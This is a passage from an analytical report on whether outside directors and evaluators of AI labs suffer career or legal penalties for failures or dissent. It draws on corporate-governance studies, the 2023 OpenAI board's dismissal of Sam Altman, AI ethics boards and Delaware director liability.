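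Over two annual meetings, 18.8% of outside directors left the backdating companies, against 15.3% elsewhere. The difference came from members of the current compensation committee. Directors who had served on that committee during the backdating but had since moved to the audit committee left no more often than usual. Ertimur and colleagues suggest that boards may have replaced current committee members to placate shareholders and regulators. A compensation committee member had a 12.8% chance of leaving a company with no backdating, but a 33.9% chance of leaving a backdating company with both a large restatement and poor performance.

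Outside directors fare much better than executives who sit on the board. Hoi and Robin (2010), in *Labor market consequences of accounting fraud*, followed directors for three years after accusations of accounting fraud. Executive directors were more than twice as likely as non-executives to lose their seat at the accused company, and at least five times as likely to lose a seat elsewhere. This seems fair, since executives run the company, but it also means that an independent overseer has less to fear from a failure than the managers do.

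Women and directors from ethnic minorities lost fewer seats on other boards than white men did after a fraud. Wernicke (2021), in *Unintended Consequences*, describes research with Ivana Naumovska and Edward Zajac on 2,030 directors of large American companies whose accounting frauds became public between 1996 and 2012. Over the next three years, the net loss of other seats was 21.65% smaller for women and minority directors. Wernicke attributes this to companies wanting more diverse boards and believing that suitable candidates were scarce, not to an end to discrimination. Consistent with this, a director who was the only woman or minority member on another company's board had a 20% chance of leaving it, compared with 48% if the board had two others.

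Scarcity also seems to protect some executives linked to governance failures. *Tainted Executives as Outside Directors*, a conference paper, reports that they were more likely to gain directorships than executives with clean records. The companies that appointed them tended to be less visible or to need specialized knowledge.

Directors can also lose standing by dismissing the chief executive. *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation* (von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid, 2025) examined forced departures of chief executives at large and mid-sized American companies from 2003 to 2017. Afterward, votes withheld from the directors involved rose nearly 20% above the usual level at the other companies where they served, and the effect lasted at least three years. The increase was larger than after a restatement or a securities lawsuit, and only bankruptcy did more harm. The directors also tended to replace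 lost seats with new ones at smaller, less prestigious companies.

The effect is small in absolute terms. If shareholders normally withhold about 5% of votes, an increase of a fifth raises that to 6%, which threatens almost nobody's re-election. Shareholders also punished directors for a dismissal only when the board seemed to have supervised the chief executive badly, acted late or had no successor ready. But von Meyerinck and colleagues found no group of directors whose reputation improved, so directors who remove a chief executive for good reasons should not expect more support from shareholders at other companies.

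Directors have benefited from other kinds of independence. Srinivasan cites a 2003 study by Jeffrey Coles and Chun-Keung Hoi of companies that could protect themselves against takeovers. Directors of companies that declined the protection were three times as likely to gain new board seats as directors of companies that took it.

### Dismissed, or gone by choice?

Companies rarely explain why a director left, so most of these studies cannot separate dismissals from resignations. Srinivasan's figures include directors who were pushed out by the board, did not want to spend months on repair work, or were about to retire. According to *Cleaning house or jumping ship?* (Marcel and Cowen, 2014), the two main possibilities are that the board replaces directors to win back investors' confidence or that directors leave to protect their own reputations.

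Directors probably leave voluntarily more often at prestigious companies. Boivie, Graffin and Pollock (2012) found that a seat on a prestigious board loses some of its value to a director when events tarnish the company. At companies with little prestige, the same events made directors less likely to leave. Frontier AI labs are highly prestigious, so a scandal at one could lead directors to resign without being asked.

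Shareholder votes avoid this difficulty, because directors cannot choose to receive fewer votes. Share prices offer another clue. Ertimur and colleagues found 48 departures from backdating companies that coincided with no other news. The companies' shares rose by an average of 0.94% around the announcement, and by 2.40% for the 19 departures in the most severe cases. Investors seem to have welcomed those departures, though 19 cases are too few to be sure.

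The distinction may not matter much to candidates deciding whether to join a board, since they would lose the seat either way. It matters more for how directors behave after joining, because an easy exit gives them a reason to leave before trouble becomes public.

The studies also leave out some failures. Srinivasan had to drop 187 companies that had merged or left the stock exchange, and suspects that their directors fared worst. The count of other seats covers only listed companies, so a director who moved to a private company or a charity would appear to have lost a seat.

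Undetected failures leave a bigger gap in accountability. Ertimur and colleagues looked at companies whose option grants followed a pattern that suggested backdating, but which nobody had publicly investigated. Their directors didn't lose votes or leave their boards at a higher rate. Some of those companies may have been innocent, or may have backdated only once or twice. If the rest escaped notice, directors are penalized for exposure and not for the failure itself, and a director who helps keep a problem quiet may fare better than one who reveals it.

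### How far this applies to AI labs

The research applies to some of the labs' overseers much better than to others. Vas Narasimhan, who sits on Anthropic's board, also runs Novartis, a listed company. Srinivasan found that when a company restated its profits downward, shares in companies whose chief executives sat on its board fell by 1.41% relative to their industry over two days. Novartis's shareholders would therefore have some reason to worry about a scandal at Anthropic. Narasimhan would also have some protection, because sitting chief executives lost fewer board seats than other directors.

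Many other overseers, such as the academics Christopher Stubbs and Zico Kolter and the former officials Ben Bernanke and Paul Nakasone, built their reputations outside business. A count of board seats would miss most of what they could lose after a failure. A tenured professor would normally keep the job, but might lose the respect of colleagues, invitations to advise governments or the trust of research funders. None of these studies measures such losses. They could well be larger than the loss of a board seat for someone like the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose peers would judge the failure and understand its technical details.

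Public shareholders do not elect most of the people who oversee the two labs. They could withhold votes from one of these overseers only at another listed company where that person is a director. Even there, von Meyerinck and colleagues found that directors lost votes mainly when large institutional investors held substantial stakes in both companies.

State attorneys general could also penalize the directors of OpenAI's foundation by banning them from future board service. According to the National Law Review, attorneys general have become more willing to settle misconduct cases at nonprofits on terms that require directors to resign and accept such a ban. A ban would badly hurt a professional director but would matter less to a professor who never wanted another board seat.

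It may also be harder to establish who was responsible for a failure at a lab. A financial restatement has a date, an amount and a committee that was supposed to prevent it. If a model helped someone carry out an attack, people might argue for years about how much difference the model made and what the overseers knew beforehand. Much of the evidence would be confidential. Without a clear finding of fault, other boards, universities and governments would have little basis for treating a careless overseer differently from a careful one.

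A public disaster might instead damage all the overseers, including any who had objected in private. The studies of audit and compensation committees suggest that safety committee members would suffer most. At OpenAI, Kolter would be the most exposed, because people would expect someone with his expertise to have prevented the failure. Financial experts lost more seats than other directors after a restatement, and a machine-learning expert could face the same reaction after an AI accident.

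The shortage of such experts would help them. If companies with specialized needs hire executives with a scandal in their past, a lab or government that needs someone who understands frontier models may overlook one bad episode. Embedded evaluators are even scarcer. Missing a danger would hurt METR's public reputation, but the labs decide which evaluators to admit, and a lab might not mind that an evaluator had been too lenient with a competitor.

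## Do outside directors speak up, or leave before the trouble is public?

A director who expects to lose other board seats after a scandal has a reason to prevent one. But the same fear can make a director keep a problem quiet, since a failure that nobody discovers doesn't threaten those seats, or resign before the news breaks.

Some evidence suggests that directors oversee management better when they fear the consequences of failing. According to *Independent Director Reputation Incentives*, companies take fewer actions that hurt shareholders when more of their independent directors rank their seat on that board highly. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* reports that independent directors in China voted against management more often after regulators penalized another director in their network for negligence.

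A much larger penalty can drive directors out instead. In March 2020 a revised Chinese securities law raised penalties 17-fold for directors of companies that misreport their finances. Beneish, Lu and colleagues (2022) reasoned that, with fees unchanged, the highest risk of detection a director would accept would fall by the same factor, for example from 17% to 1%. Resignations rose, particularly at companies more likely to misreport and at those that paid directors less.

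### Leaving before the news

Outside directors can leave more easily than managers. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2010), in *The dark side of outside directors*, point out that a manager who resigns from the board will probably lose the job too, so one who sees trouble coming may do best to stay and fix it. An outside director gives up only a part-time post, and may escape the blame and many extra meetings.

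Their later paper, *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (2015), covers 7,154 departures of independent directors from listed American companies between 1999 and 2010. Many of these directors had simply reached retirement age. The researchers therefore estimated each director's chance of staying another year from age, attendance, other commitments and the company's performance. They called a departure a surprise if that chance had been above 75%, which was true of about 30% of departures. Companies that lost a director by surprise had more trouble over the next 12 months:

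| Event | Usual frequency per year | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement because of irregularities | 1.6% | 0.4 points |
| Class action alleging securities fraud | 3.8% | 0.9 points |
| Extreme monthly fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or a badly received acquisition | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

Expected departures did not predict trouble. After surprise departures, the companies' shares also underperformed those of companies that had lost no independent director, by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a month. Still, a single resignation is a weak warning, because by these figures nearly four in five surprise departures were not followed by a bad event within the year.

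Fahlenbrach and colleagues tested whether losing a good director causes the trouble. They used the deaths of 124 independent directors, since a death removes a director for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. Companies did no worse after these deaths, which suggests that the directors who resigned had seen trouble coming. With so few deaths, though, the test could miss a modest effect. In their earlier paper, they also noted that the misstatement or alleged fraud had probably happened while the departing director was still on the board.

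Yanmin Gao, Jeong-Bon Kim, Desmond Tsang and Haibin Wu studied companies while a fraud was under way but still hidden. Outside directors' turnover was 19.5% at these companies and 12.3% at similar companies without a fraud, according to Alpha Architect's *Go Before the Whistle Blows*, a summary of their study. Turnover was higher for more serious frauds, such as those involving invented transactions. Women, directors with larger shareholdings and directors with seats on several other boards were the most likely to leave.

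Directors with seats on several boards had more to lose from a scandal, so their departures fit the idea that people leave to protect their reputations. Women's departures are harder to interpret, because some of the women may have left under pressure. *Falling through the Glass Ceiling* (Liu, Malik and Schoenfeld, 2022) found that after a restatement women became more likely to leave than men on the same board, especially when the chair was a man, and that the women who left received fewer directorships elsewhere.

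In *Walking Away Rather Than Blowing the Whistle*, Tsang told Jezer-Morton that the directors seemed to walk away "instead of fixing the problem." But he and his colleagues did not interview any directors, so they could not tell who had tried to fix it before leaving.

### Resigning without saying why

A resignation can warn shareholders if the director explains it. Before August 2004, American companies had to disclose that a director had resigned over a disagreement only if the director asked them to. Companies must now report departures routinely, but they seldom mention a dispute. Eckstein and Granov (2024), in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, examined 3,825 resignations at S&P 500 companies between 2016 and 2024 and found that companies attributed only four to a disagreement. Resignations over a disagreement often came after the conflict was public, when investors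 could learn little from them.

Disagreements are surely more common than that. When Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, the company reported no disagreement, but journalists later described a dispute over Meta's investment in virtual worlds. Keren Bar-Hava and Benjamin Segal studied 900 departures between 2004 and 2007 and found that a company's risk of litigation rose after a director left, whatever reason the director gave.

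Directors have several reasons to resign quietly. Eckstein and Granov argue that other companies regard a director who resigns in protest as a troublemaker, and that directors don't want to expose friends on the board to investigation. Two Delaware court decisions in 2013 also left directors unsure whether resigning in protest could make them personally liable.

Cassandra Marshall nevertheless found 278 resignations that followed boardroom disputes, and Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen studied 181 such resignations at 80 small companies between 1994 and 2006. In Agrawal and Chen's sample, share prices fell when the disputes became public, and the companies performed worse over the next year and were more likely to leave the stock exchange later. These 80 companies lost more than two directors each on average, so a director who falls out with management is often not the only one to resign.

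Age also seems to matter. Michaël Dewally and Sarah Peck compared 52 public resignations with 52 quiet ones. Younger directors who were still working were more likely to resign publicly, usually from companies that were performing poorly. They had longer careers to protect, so they had more to gain from showing that they had not gone along with management.

### Why a board can stay quiet for so long

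In 1998 Vincent Warther published a model of why directors may vote to keep a manager they privately doubt. In a simple version, the board consists of the manager and two outside directors. Each outsider sees some private evidence of the manager's ability and then votes. The manager loses the job if both vote against him or her, but if only one does, the manager stays and removes the dissenter.

Suppose losing the seat would cost an outsider $300,000 and getting rid of a bad manager is worth $100,000 to that person. If *c* is the chance that the other outsider also votes against the manager, dissent is worthwhile when

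*c* × 100,000 > (1 − *c*) × 300,000

which requires *c* to be above 75%. Two directors who have both concluded that the manager should go will therefore both vote to keep the manager if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to agree. When the evidence becomes bad enough for each to be confident of the other, they both switch. From outside, the board looks contented until the day it dismisses the chief executive.

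A unanimous vote is poor evidence that directors agree. Directors can ask each other's views before a vote, but a colleague who disagrees may tell the manager. Managers also control much of the information directors would need to build a case, and other members of the corporate elite may punish a director who introduces conflict, according to research cited in *Network centrality and dissent voting by directors on boards*.

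The threat in Warther's model would be weaker for the directors Anthropic's trust elects, because the chief executive cannot remove them. They would still need allies to win a vote and could misjudge what their colleagues think.

### How Chinese directors vote

American companies do not publish how each director voted. Chinese listed companies have had to do so since 2004, and they must name any independent director who dissents and give the director's opinion. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected every proposal from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director voted no or abstained. They counted abstentions as dissent because a proposal needs a majority of votes in favour. To find out which directors dissent, they compared directors voting on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals could not explain the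 results.

They found 859 such proposals. Dissent occurred at about 0.6% of board meetings, and only 5.9% of independent directors ever dissented during the nine years. Other researchers studied board minutes in Israel and found that directors disagreed with the chief executive at about 2% of meetings.

Most Chinese directors who dissented did so alone, and 92% of the proposals passed anyway. Dissent still had consequences because the public learned of it. Press coverage of the company rose to more than four times its usual level that week, and its shares fell by 2% to 2.6% relative to the market. The securities regulator almost always opened an investigation. In the dissent decision, *q*, the chance of changing the outcome, was low inside the boardroom but higher once outsiders could react. Outsiders can't react in this way when a director of an AI lab loses a confidential vote.

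Directors with better reputations dissented more often, whether Jiang and colleagues measured reputation by press mentions or by other board seats. Younger directors also dissented more, but mainly if they were already well known. Lawyers were the most likely to dissent. Chief executives and chairs of other companies were the least likely, perhaps because they sympathized with management. Directors who shared a home province, university or former employer with one of the company's leaders also dissented less.

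The prospect of reappointment discouraged directors from dissenting. Chinese independent directors can serve at most two three-year terms at a company, and those in their first term were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term colleagues voting on the same proposal.

*Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (Ma and Khanna, 2013) found an even stronger effect of timing. Directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left, and in the last 60 days before they or the current chair left. Those 60-day periods made up 4% of a director's average tenure but contained 27% of the dissent, roughly nine times the rate at other times. Even then, most dissenting directors gave mild reasons and avoided openly criticizing management. The published version (2015) interprets this as the end of an exchange in which directors support the person who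 gave them the seat.

### What dissent did to their careers

Jiang and colleagues compared dissenters with directors who had not dissented:

| Outcome | Dissenters | Other directors |
|---|---|---|
| Reappointed for another term | 44.6% | 55.6% |
| Left before the term ended | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Seats lost at other companies, among those with several seats | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| New seats elsewhere within three years | 0.15 more than colleagues | – |

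Dissenters were more likely to leave the board of the company they had opposed but not other boards, so they were probably not retiring from board work altogether. For a first-term director, the lower chance of reappointment and the higher chance of leaving early add up to a loss of at most 0.15 of a seat, about the same as the average gain at other companies. Both the early departures and the new seats were concentrated among lesser-known directors, while well-known directors saw little change in either.

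Dissent also gave directors some protection from regulators. When regulators sanctioned a company, they penalized 44% of the independent directors who had served during the wrongdoing. Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissenting reduced a director's risk to about 31%, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. A dissenter's fellow directors seemed to benefit too, which gives each director a reason to let somebody else object.

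Ma and Khanna found worse outcomes for dissenters, who were significantly more likely to leave the market for directorships altogether, at an estimated cost of more than 10% of their annual income. The results may differ partly because Ma and Khanna used joint written opinions by a company's independent directors. Jiang and colleagues point out that these opinions are not binding and give a considerably smaller sample than the votes. Also, if many directors object only when they are about to leave, some may have been planning to give up board work anyway.

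Both results could be true of different directors. In a summary of their work, Khanna and Ma (2013) advise Chinese directors to build a public reputation for active monitoring and a "private" one for being friendly with controlling shareholders and management. A director who dissents openly improves the public reputation but damages the private one, and the effect on their career depends on who chooses the director for the next board seat.

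### Is it costlier to dissent or to stay silent?

The American and Chinese results allow a rough comparison. The average American outside director loses about 0.3 of a seat after a serious failure, by the estimate made earlier from Srinivasan's figures. A first-term Chinese director who dissented lost up to 0.15 of a seat at the company. If objecting removed the whole penalty for the failure, and dissent brought no new seats, a director could expect to lose less by speaking up only when the chance of a public scandal was above 50%. If objecting removed just 30% of the penalty, roughly the reduction Chinese dissenters got from regulators, a director would lose less by staying silent even if a scandal were certain.

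Adding the 0.15 of a seat that dissenters gained elsewhere reverses the answer, because they then have no net loss of seats on average. A dissenter's prospects therefore depend heavily on whether anyone else wants to hire a known dissenter. An embedded evaluator can't count on that, because there are so few possible clients. A professor might do better, since universities don't need a lab's approval to employ one.

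Leaving early does not avoid the penalty either. Dou (2017), in *Leaving before bad times*, found that directors who resigned shortly before a lawsuit or restatement lost more of their board seats than those who stayed through it, though fewer than those who left afterward. Doing worse than those who stayed is puzzling if they resigned to save their reputations. But they might otherwise have left afterward and lost even more seats. They may also have wanted to avoid the work.

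None of these comparisons isolates what directors lose by staying silent. Directors who stayed through a scandal include people who knew about the problem and said nothing, people who never knew, and people who objected in private. Only the first group counts as silent here, and outsiders usually can't tell who belongs to it.

How much directors suffer for dissenting is uncertain for a different reason: they choose when to dissent. Those who voted against management in China were disproportionately secure, well known or in their last term, so a typical director who dissented might suffer more than they did. Executives of other companies held 14% of independent seats in Jiang and colleagues' Chinese sample but hold about half in the United States, and top executives were the group least inclined to dissent.

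Even the low rate of dissent is hard to interpret. Khanna and Ma suspect that Chinese companies work harder to settle disagreements beforehand because the law makes dissent public. Jiang and colleagues add that managers are less likely to propose something dubious to directors they expect to object. A director known for objecting could therefore be very effective without ever casting a dissenting vote.

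## What happened to people who opposed management at AI companies?

Few overseers have openly opposed the management of an AI company, and the best-known case is OpenAI's. On November 17, 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. A handful of cases can't show how often such dissent succeeds or what usually happens to the dissenters. The known cases are also unrepresentative, because disputes that directors settled quietly went unreported. But the OpenAI case is unusually well documented, because most of the participants testified under oath in 2025 and 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

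### How OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

A nonprofit board of six people then controlled OpenAI. Three of them worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent and owned no equity: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The bylaws allowed a majority to remove any director without warning.

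Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. In a deposition in October 2025, he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several directors left in 2023. He behaved much like a director in Warther's model, who privately doubts the manager but keeps quiet until there are enough votes to remove him.

At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had spent about a year collecting evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and did not show it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions go away.

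On November 16, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed the document dismissing Altman, as Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in its announcement the next day was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this made it harder for the board to do its job. The directors named Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman quit the company within hours.

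### How Altman came back

The directors had expected the dismissal to calm the company, but Murati tried to bring Altman back, and on Sunday night they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever later testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

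Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI but had received almost no notice of the dismissal, made the threat credible. On Sunday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them, so employees could leave together and keep working for the same boss. Courthouse News reports that Nadella testified he also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining a competitor.

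Many employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and Fortune (2023) called it "as good as dead" without Altman. Thrive went ahead with its plans, assuming he would return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Fortune's reporter also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the staff petition. This doesn't show how many people signed for the money. Some surely admired Altman or feared for the company's research, and once most colleagues had signed, refusing would have been conspicuous.

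The directors gave way on November 21, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, also joined. The dissenters did get Altman to accept an outside investigation, and they kept him and Brockman from immediately regaining their board seats.

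### Why legal power was not enough

Four votes out of six would seem to put *q*, the chance that dissent changes the outcome, close to one. But a decision also has to survive the reaction to it, so for a dismissal

*q* = chance of winning the vote × chance that the decision lasts

OpenAI's directors were sure they had the legal authority to fire Altman, but they badly misjudged whether they could make the decision stick. They controlled the legal entity, but the company's value lay largely in employees who could quit and in computing power that Microsoft supplied. Altman has said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called that a governance failure, according to California Insider.

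The board's silence about its reasons made the second chance smaller. Its announcement gave no example of what Altman had done, so people speculated. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a movement Toner had ties to, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from directors about their decision. The board had little chance of persuading 770 employees when it couldn't persuade even Shear, the replacement chief executive it had just hired. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that he threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing.

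The directors had reasons to say little. A detailed accusation might have led Altman to sue, and it would probably have exposed Murati as a source. They needed Murati to speak for herself. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own complaints had helped cause the dismissal.

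Secrecy before the vote had a similar drawback. It kept Altman from organizing against the directors, but it also meant they couldn't find out whether Microsoft, senior managers or the staff would support them. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. A week of discreet conversations might have shown him he was wrong, though it might also have ended the attempt to remove Altman.

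### The directors' case

The four directors' central claim was that they could not supervise a chief executive whose word they could not trust. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* lists some of their complaints:

- Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.
- He did not mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.
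- He personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, worth $175 million, which surprised directors. Altman said he did not benefit from it.

Toner also testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single decisive incident, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. In video testimony covered by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley described repeated crises, lies, and senior managers who had brought their own concerns to the board. She said others in the company were copying the dishonesty, and that the board's oversight was weakening just as the safety stakes were about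 to rise.

On this view, warning Altman first would have given him time to defeat the board. The directors also did not accept that saving the company was their highest duty. Toner told executives that even OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and she held to this under pressure. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that a company lawyer told her she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign at once, which Toner called an intimidation tactic.

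### The case for Altman

Altman's supporters thought the board had acted recklessly on thin evidence, and Nadella called the episode "amateur city". Sutskever's own testimony supports their criticism. He admitted that he had relied on Murati for much of the memo and had not checked her accounts with the people involved, including executives the memo named as witnesses. He no longer knew whether one of its central claims, about the safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model, was right. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

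They also argued that the dismissal endangered the mission it was meant to protect. If nearly all the staff had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have built the same technology there, without a nonprofit board to oversee them. Murati still says that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without Altman, according to iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). She testified that her complaints had been "completely management related", which is consistent with wanting him to manage better but not wanting the company to lose him.

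Some supporters also doubted the directors' motives. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point favoured removing her. He recalled that the board discussed a merger with Anthropic the day after the dismissal, and that Toner was the most supportive director. The talks ended quickly, but the offer to hand the company to a competitor looked like proof of bad motives to people who already distrusted the board.

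Altman denies being dishonest. Asked at the trial about the testimony against him, he replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." His supporters could add that the people who worked with him most closely, including two of his main accusers, signed the letter asking for his return.

### What the investigation found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that the board's announcement had accurately described its reasons. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion. Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to the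 Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

But WilmerHale also found that the directors who fired Altman had moved too fast, without a full inquiry, notice to important partners or a chance for him to respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal." The board then reappointed Altman as a director. It also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy.

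The summary doesn't settle whether Altman misled the board. Conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one, and OpenAI never released a full report. The directors who commissioned the investigation had joined the board in the deal that reinstated him, so a damning verdict would have been awkward for them. The 2026 trial didn't settle the question either, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, not the board's decision in 2023. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed the claims.

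### What became of the directors

| Director | Seat on OpenAI's board | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Lost | Stayed at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and became its interim executive director; *TIME* named her among the 100 most influential people in AI in 2024 |
| Tasha McCauley | Lost | Co-wrote an essay with Toner in 2024 arguing that AI companies cannot govern themselves; has kept a lower public profile |
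| Ilya Sutskever | Lost | Left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded an AI company, Safe Superintelligence |
| Adam D'Angelo | Kept | Still a director of the OpenAI Foundation when the company restructured in October 2025 |

All four directors who voted against Altman signed the same document, but D'Angelo kept his seat, so the vote did not by itself end a director's time at OpenAI. D'Angelo had spent the weekend negotiating a compromise, and the new board may have wanted someone who knew the old board's reasons for removing Altman.

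At first, people abused Toner online and investors portrayed her as an ideologue. But the episode also made her far better known among people who study AI policy and seems to have raised her standing with them, and her career has prospered. Georgetown, not OpenAI or its investors, decided whether she kept her main job, which supports the idea that an academic can dissent without risking their livelihood. It is unclear whether another lab would invite her onto its board.

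McCauley's path is harder to interpret. Her lower profile could reflect fewer invitations, but she could just as well have wanted it after such a difficult week.

Sutskever's wealth does not show that dissent is safe for an ordinary director. He was already one of the most respected scientists in the field, so investors were always likely to back his next company. Unlike the others, he also owned OpenAI stock, reportedly worth about $4 billion at the time of the dismissal. He testified that he had not worried about losing it when he changed sides. By May 2026 he put his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

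The reversal may have harmed safety work at OpenAI more than it harmed the directors. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety there, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. Almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left by October 2024, according to *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024). Some might have left anyway, but an overseer deciding whether to act has to consider what will happen to allies if the attempt fails.

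### Two advisory boards

Staff also brought down Google's external AI council in 2019. Google had chosen eight outsiders to discuss the ethics of its AI work, including Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her, citing her statements about transgender people and immigrants. One member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council before it had done any work. The members had not opposed management, so the case isn't evidence of what happens to people who do. But it shows a risk of accepting such a post, since a member can get caught in a public fight over someone else's appointment. The damage doesn't always last; another member, William Burns, became director of the CIA two years later.

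In 2019 Axon followed its AI ethics board's advice not to put face recognition in police body cameras. In 2022 a majority of the board advised against even a limited trial of Taser-armed drones with police. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop the drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days of announcing it.

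Resigning together probably helped. Axon could easily have explained away one departure, but losing nine members left it without a credible ethics board and gave journalists a simple story. Many others had also criticized the plan, so the resignations may not have been decisive. The nine lost little personally, because several were law professors and none depended on Axon for a career, but they gave up any influence over what the company did next.

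### Employees who raise concerns

Overseers get much of their information from employees, who can lose far more than the overseers do by speaking out. In 2024 Vox revealed that departing OpenAI staff risked losing their vested equity if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after Vox's report. Fortune (2024) called the condition a key reason that few spoke up.

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as attributing the firings to a "breach of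 trust". The public evidence isn't enough to decide between the two accounts.

The effect on colleagues may be the same whichever account is true. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two other bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during an investigation of a security incident, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. An evaluator who arrives at OpenAI now will need help from people in similar jobs, and some of them may decide it's safer to say as little as possible.

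## Can an overseer be sued, and who pays?

Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats on OpenAI's board, but none of the four had to pay damages. Shareholders often sue the directors of troubled companies, but the company or its insurer almost always pays. Most exceptions involve bankrupt companies, so if a disaster ruined an AI lab, its directors could have to pay themselves. Evaluators face different risks and have fewer protections.

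### What a director owes the company

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before they decide, so a director who approves a model's release without reading the safety report may breach it. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for themselves. Approving a release to raise the value of a private investment breaches that duty.

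Courts rarely second-guess directors' decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors were informed, honest and acting in good faith, even if the decision turned out badly. A plaintiff who alleges carelessness must normally prove gross negligence.

In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court found in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* that the directors of Trans Union had been grossly negligent in approving the company's sale at a single two-hour meeting. The ruling alarmed directors, and insurance was already becoming expensive. The next year Delaware allowed exculpation, a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal profit. Vick writes in *Cooking Caremark?* that such clauses have since become "ubiquitous".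 A shareholder who wants damages from a Delaware director therefore usually has to prove bad faith or disloyalty.

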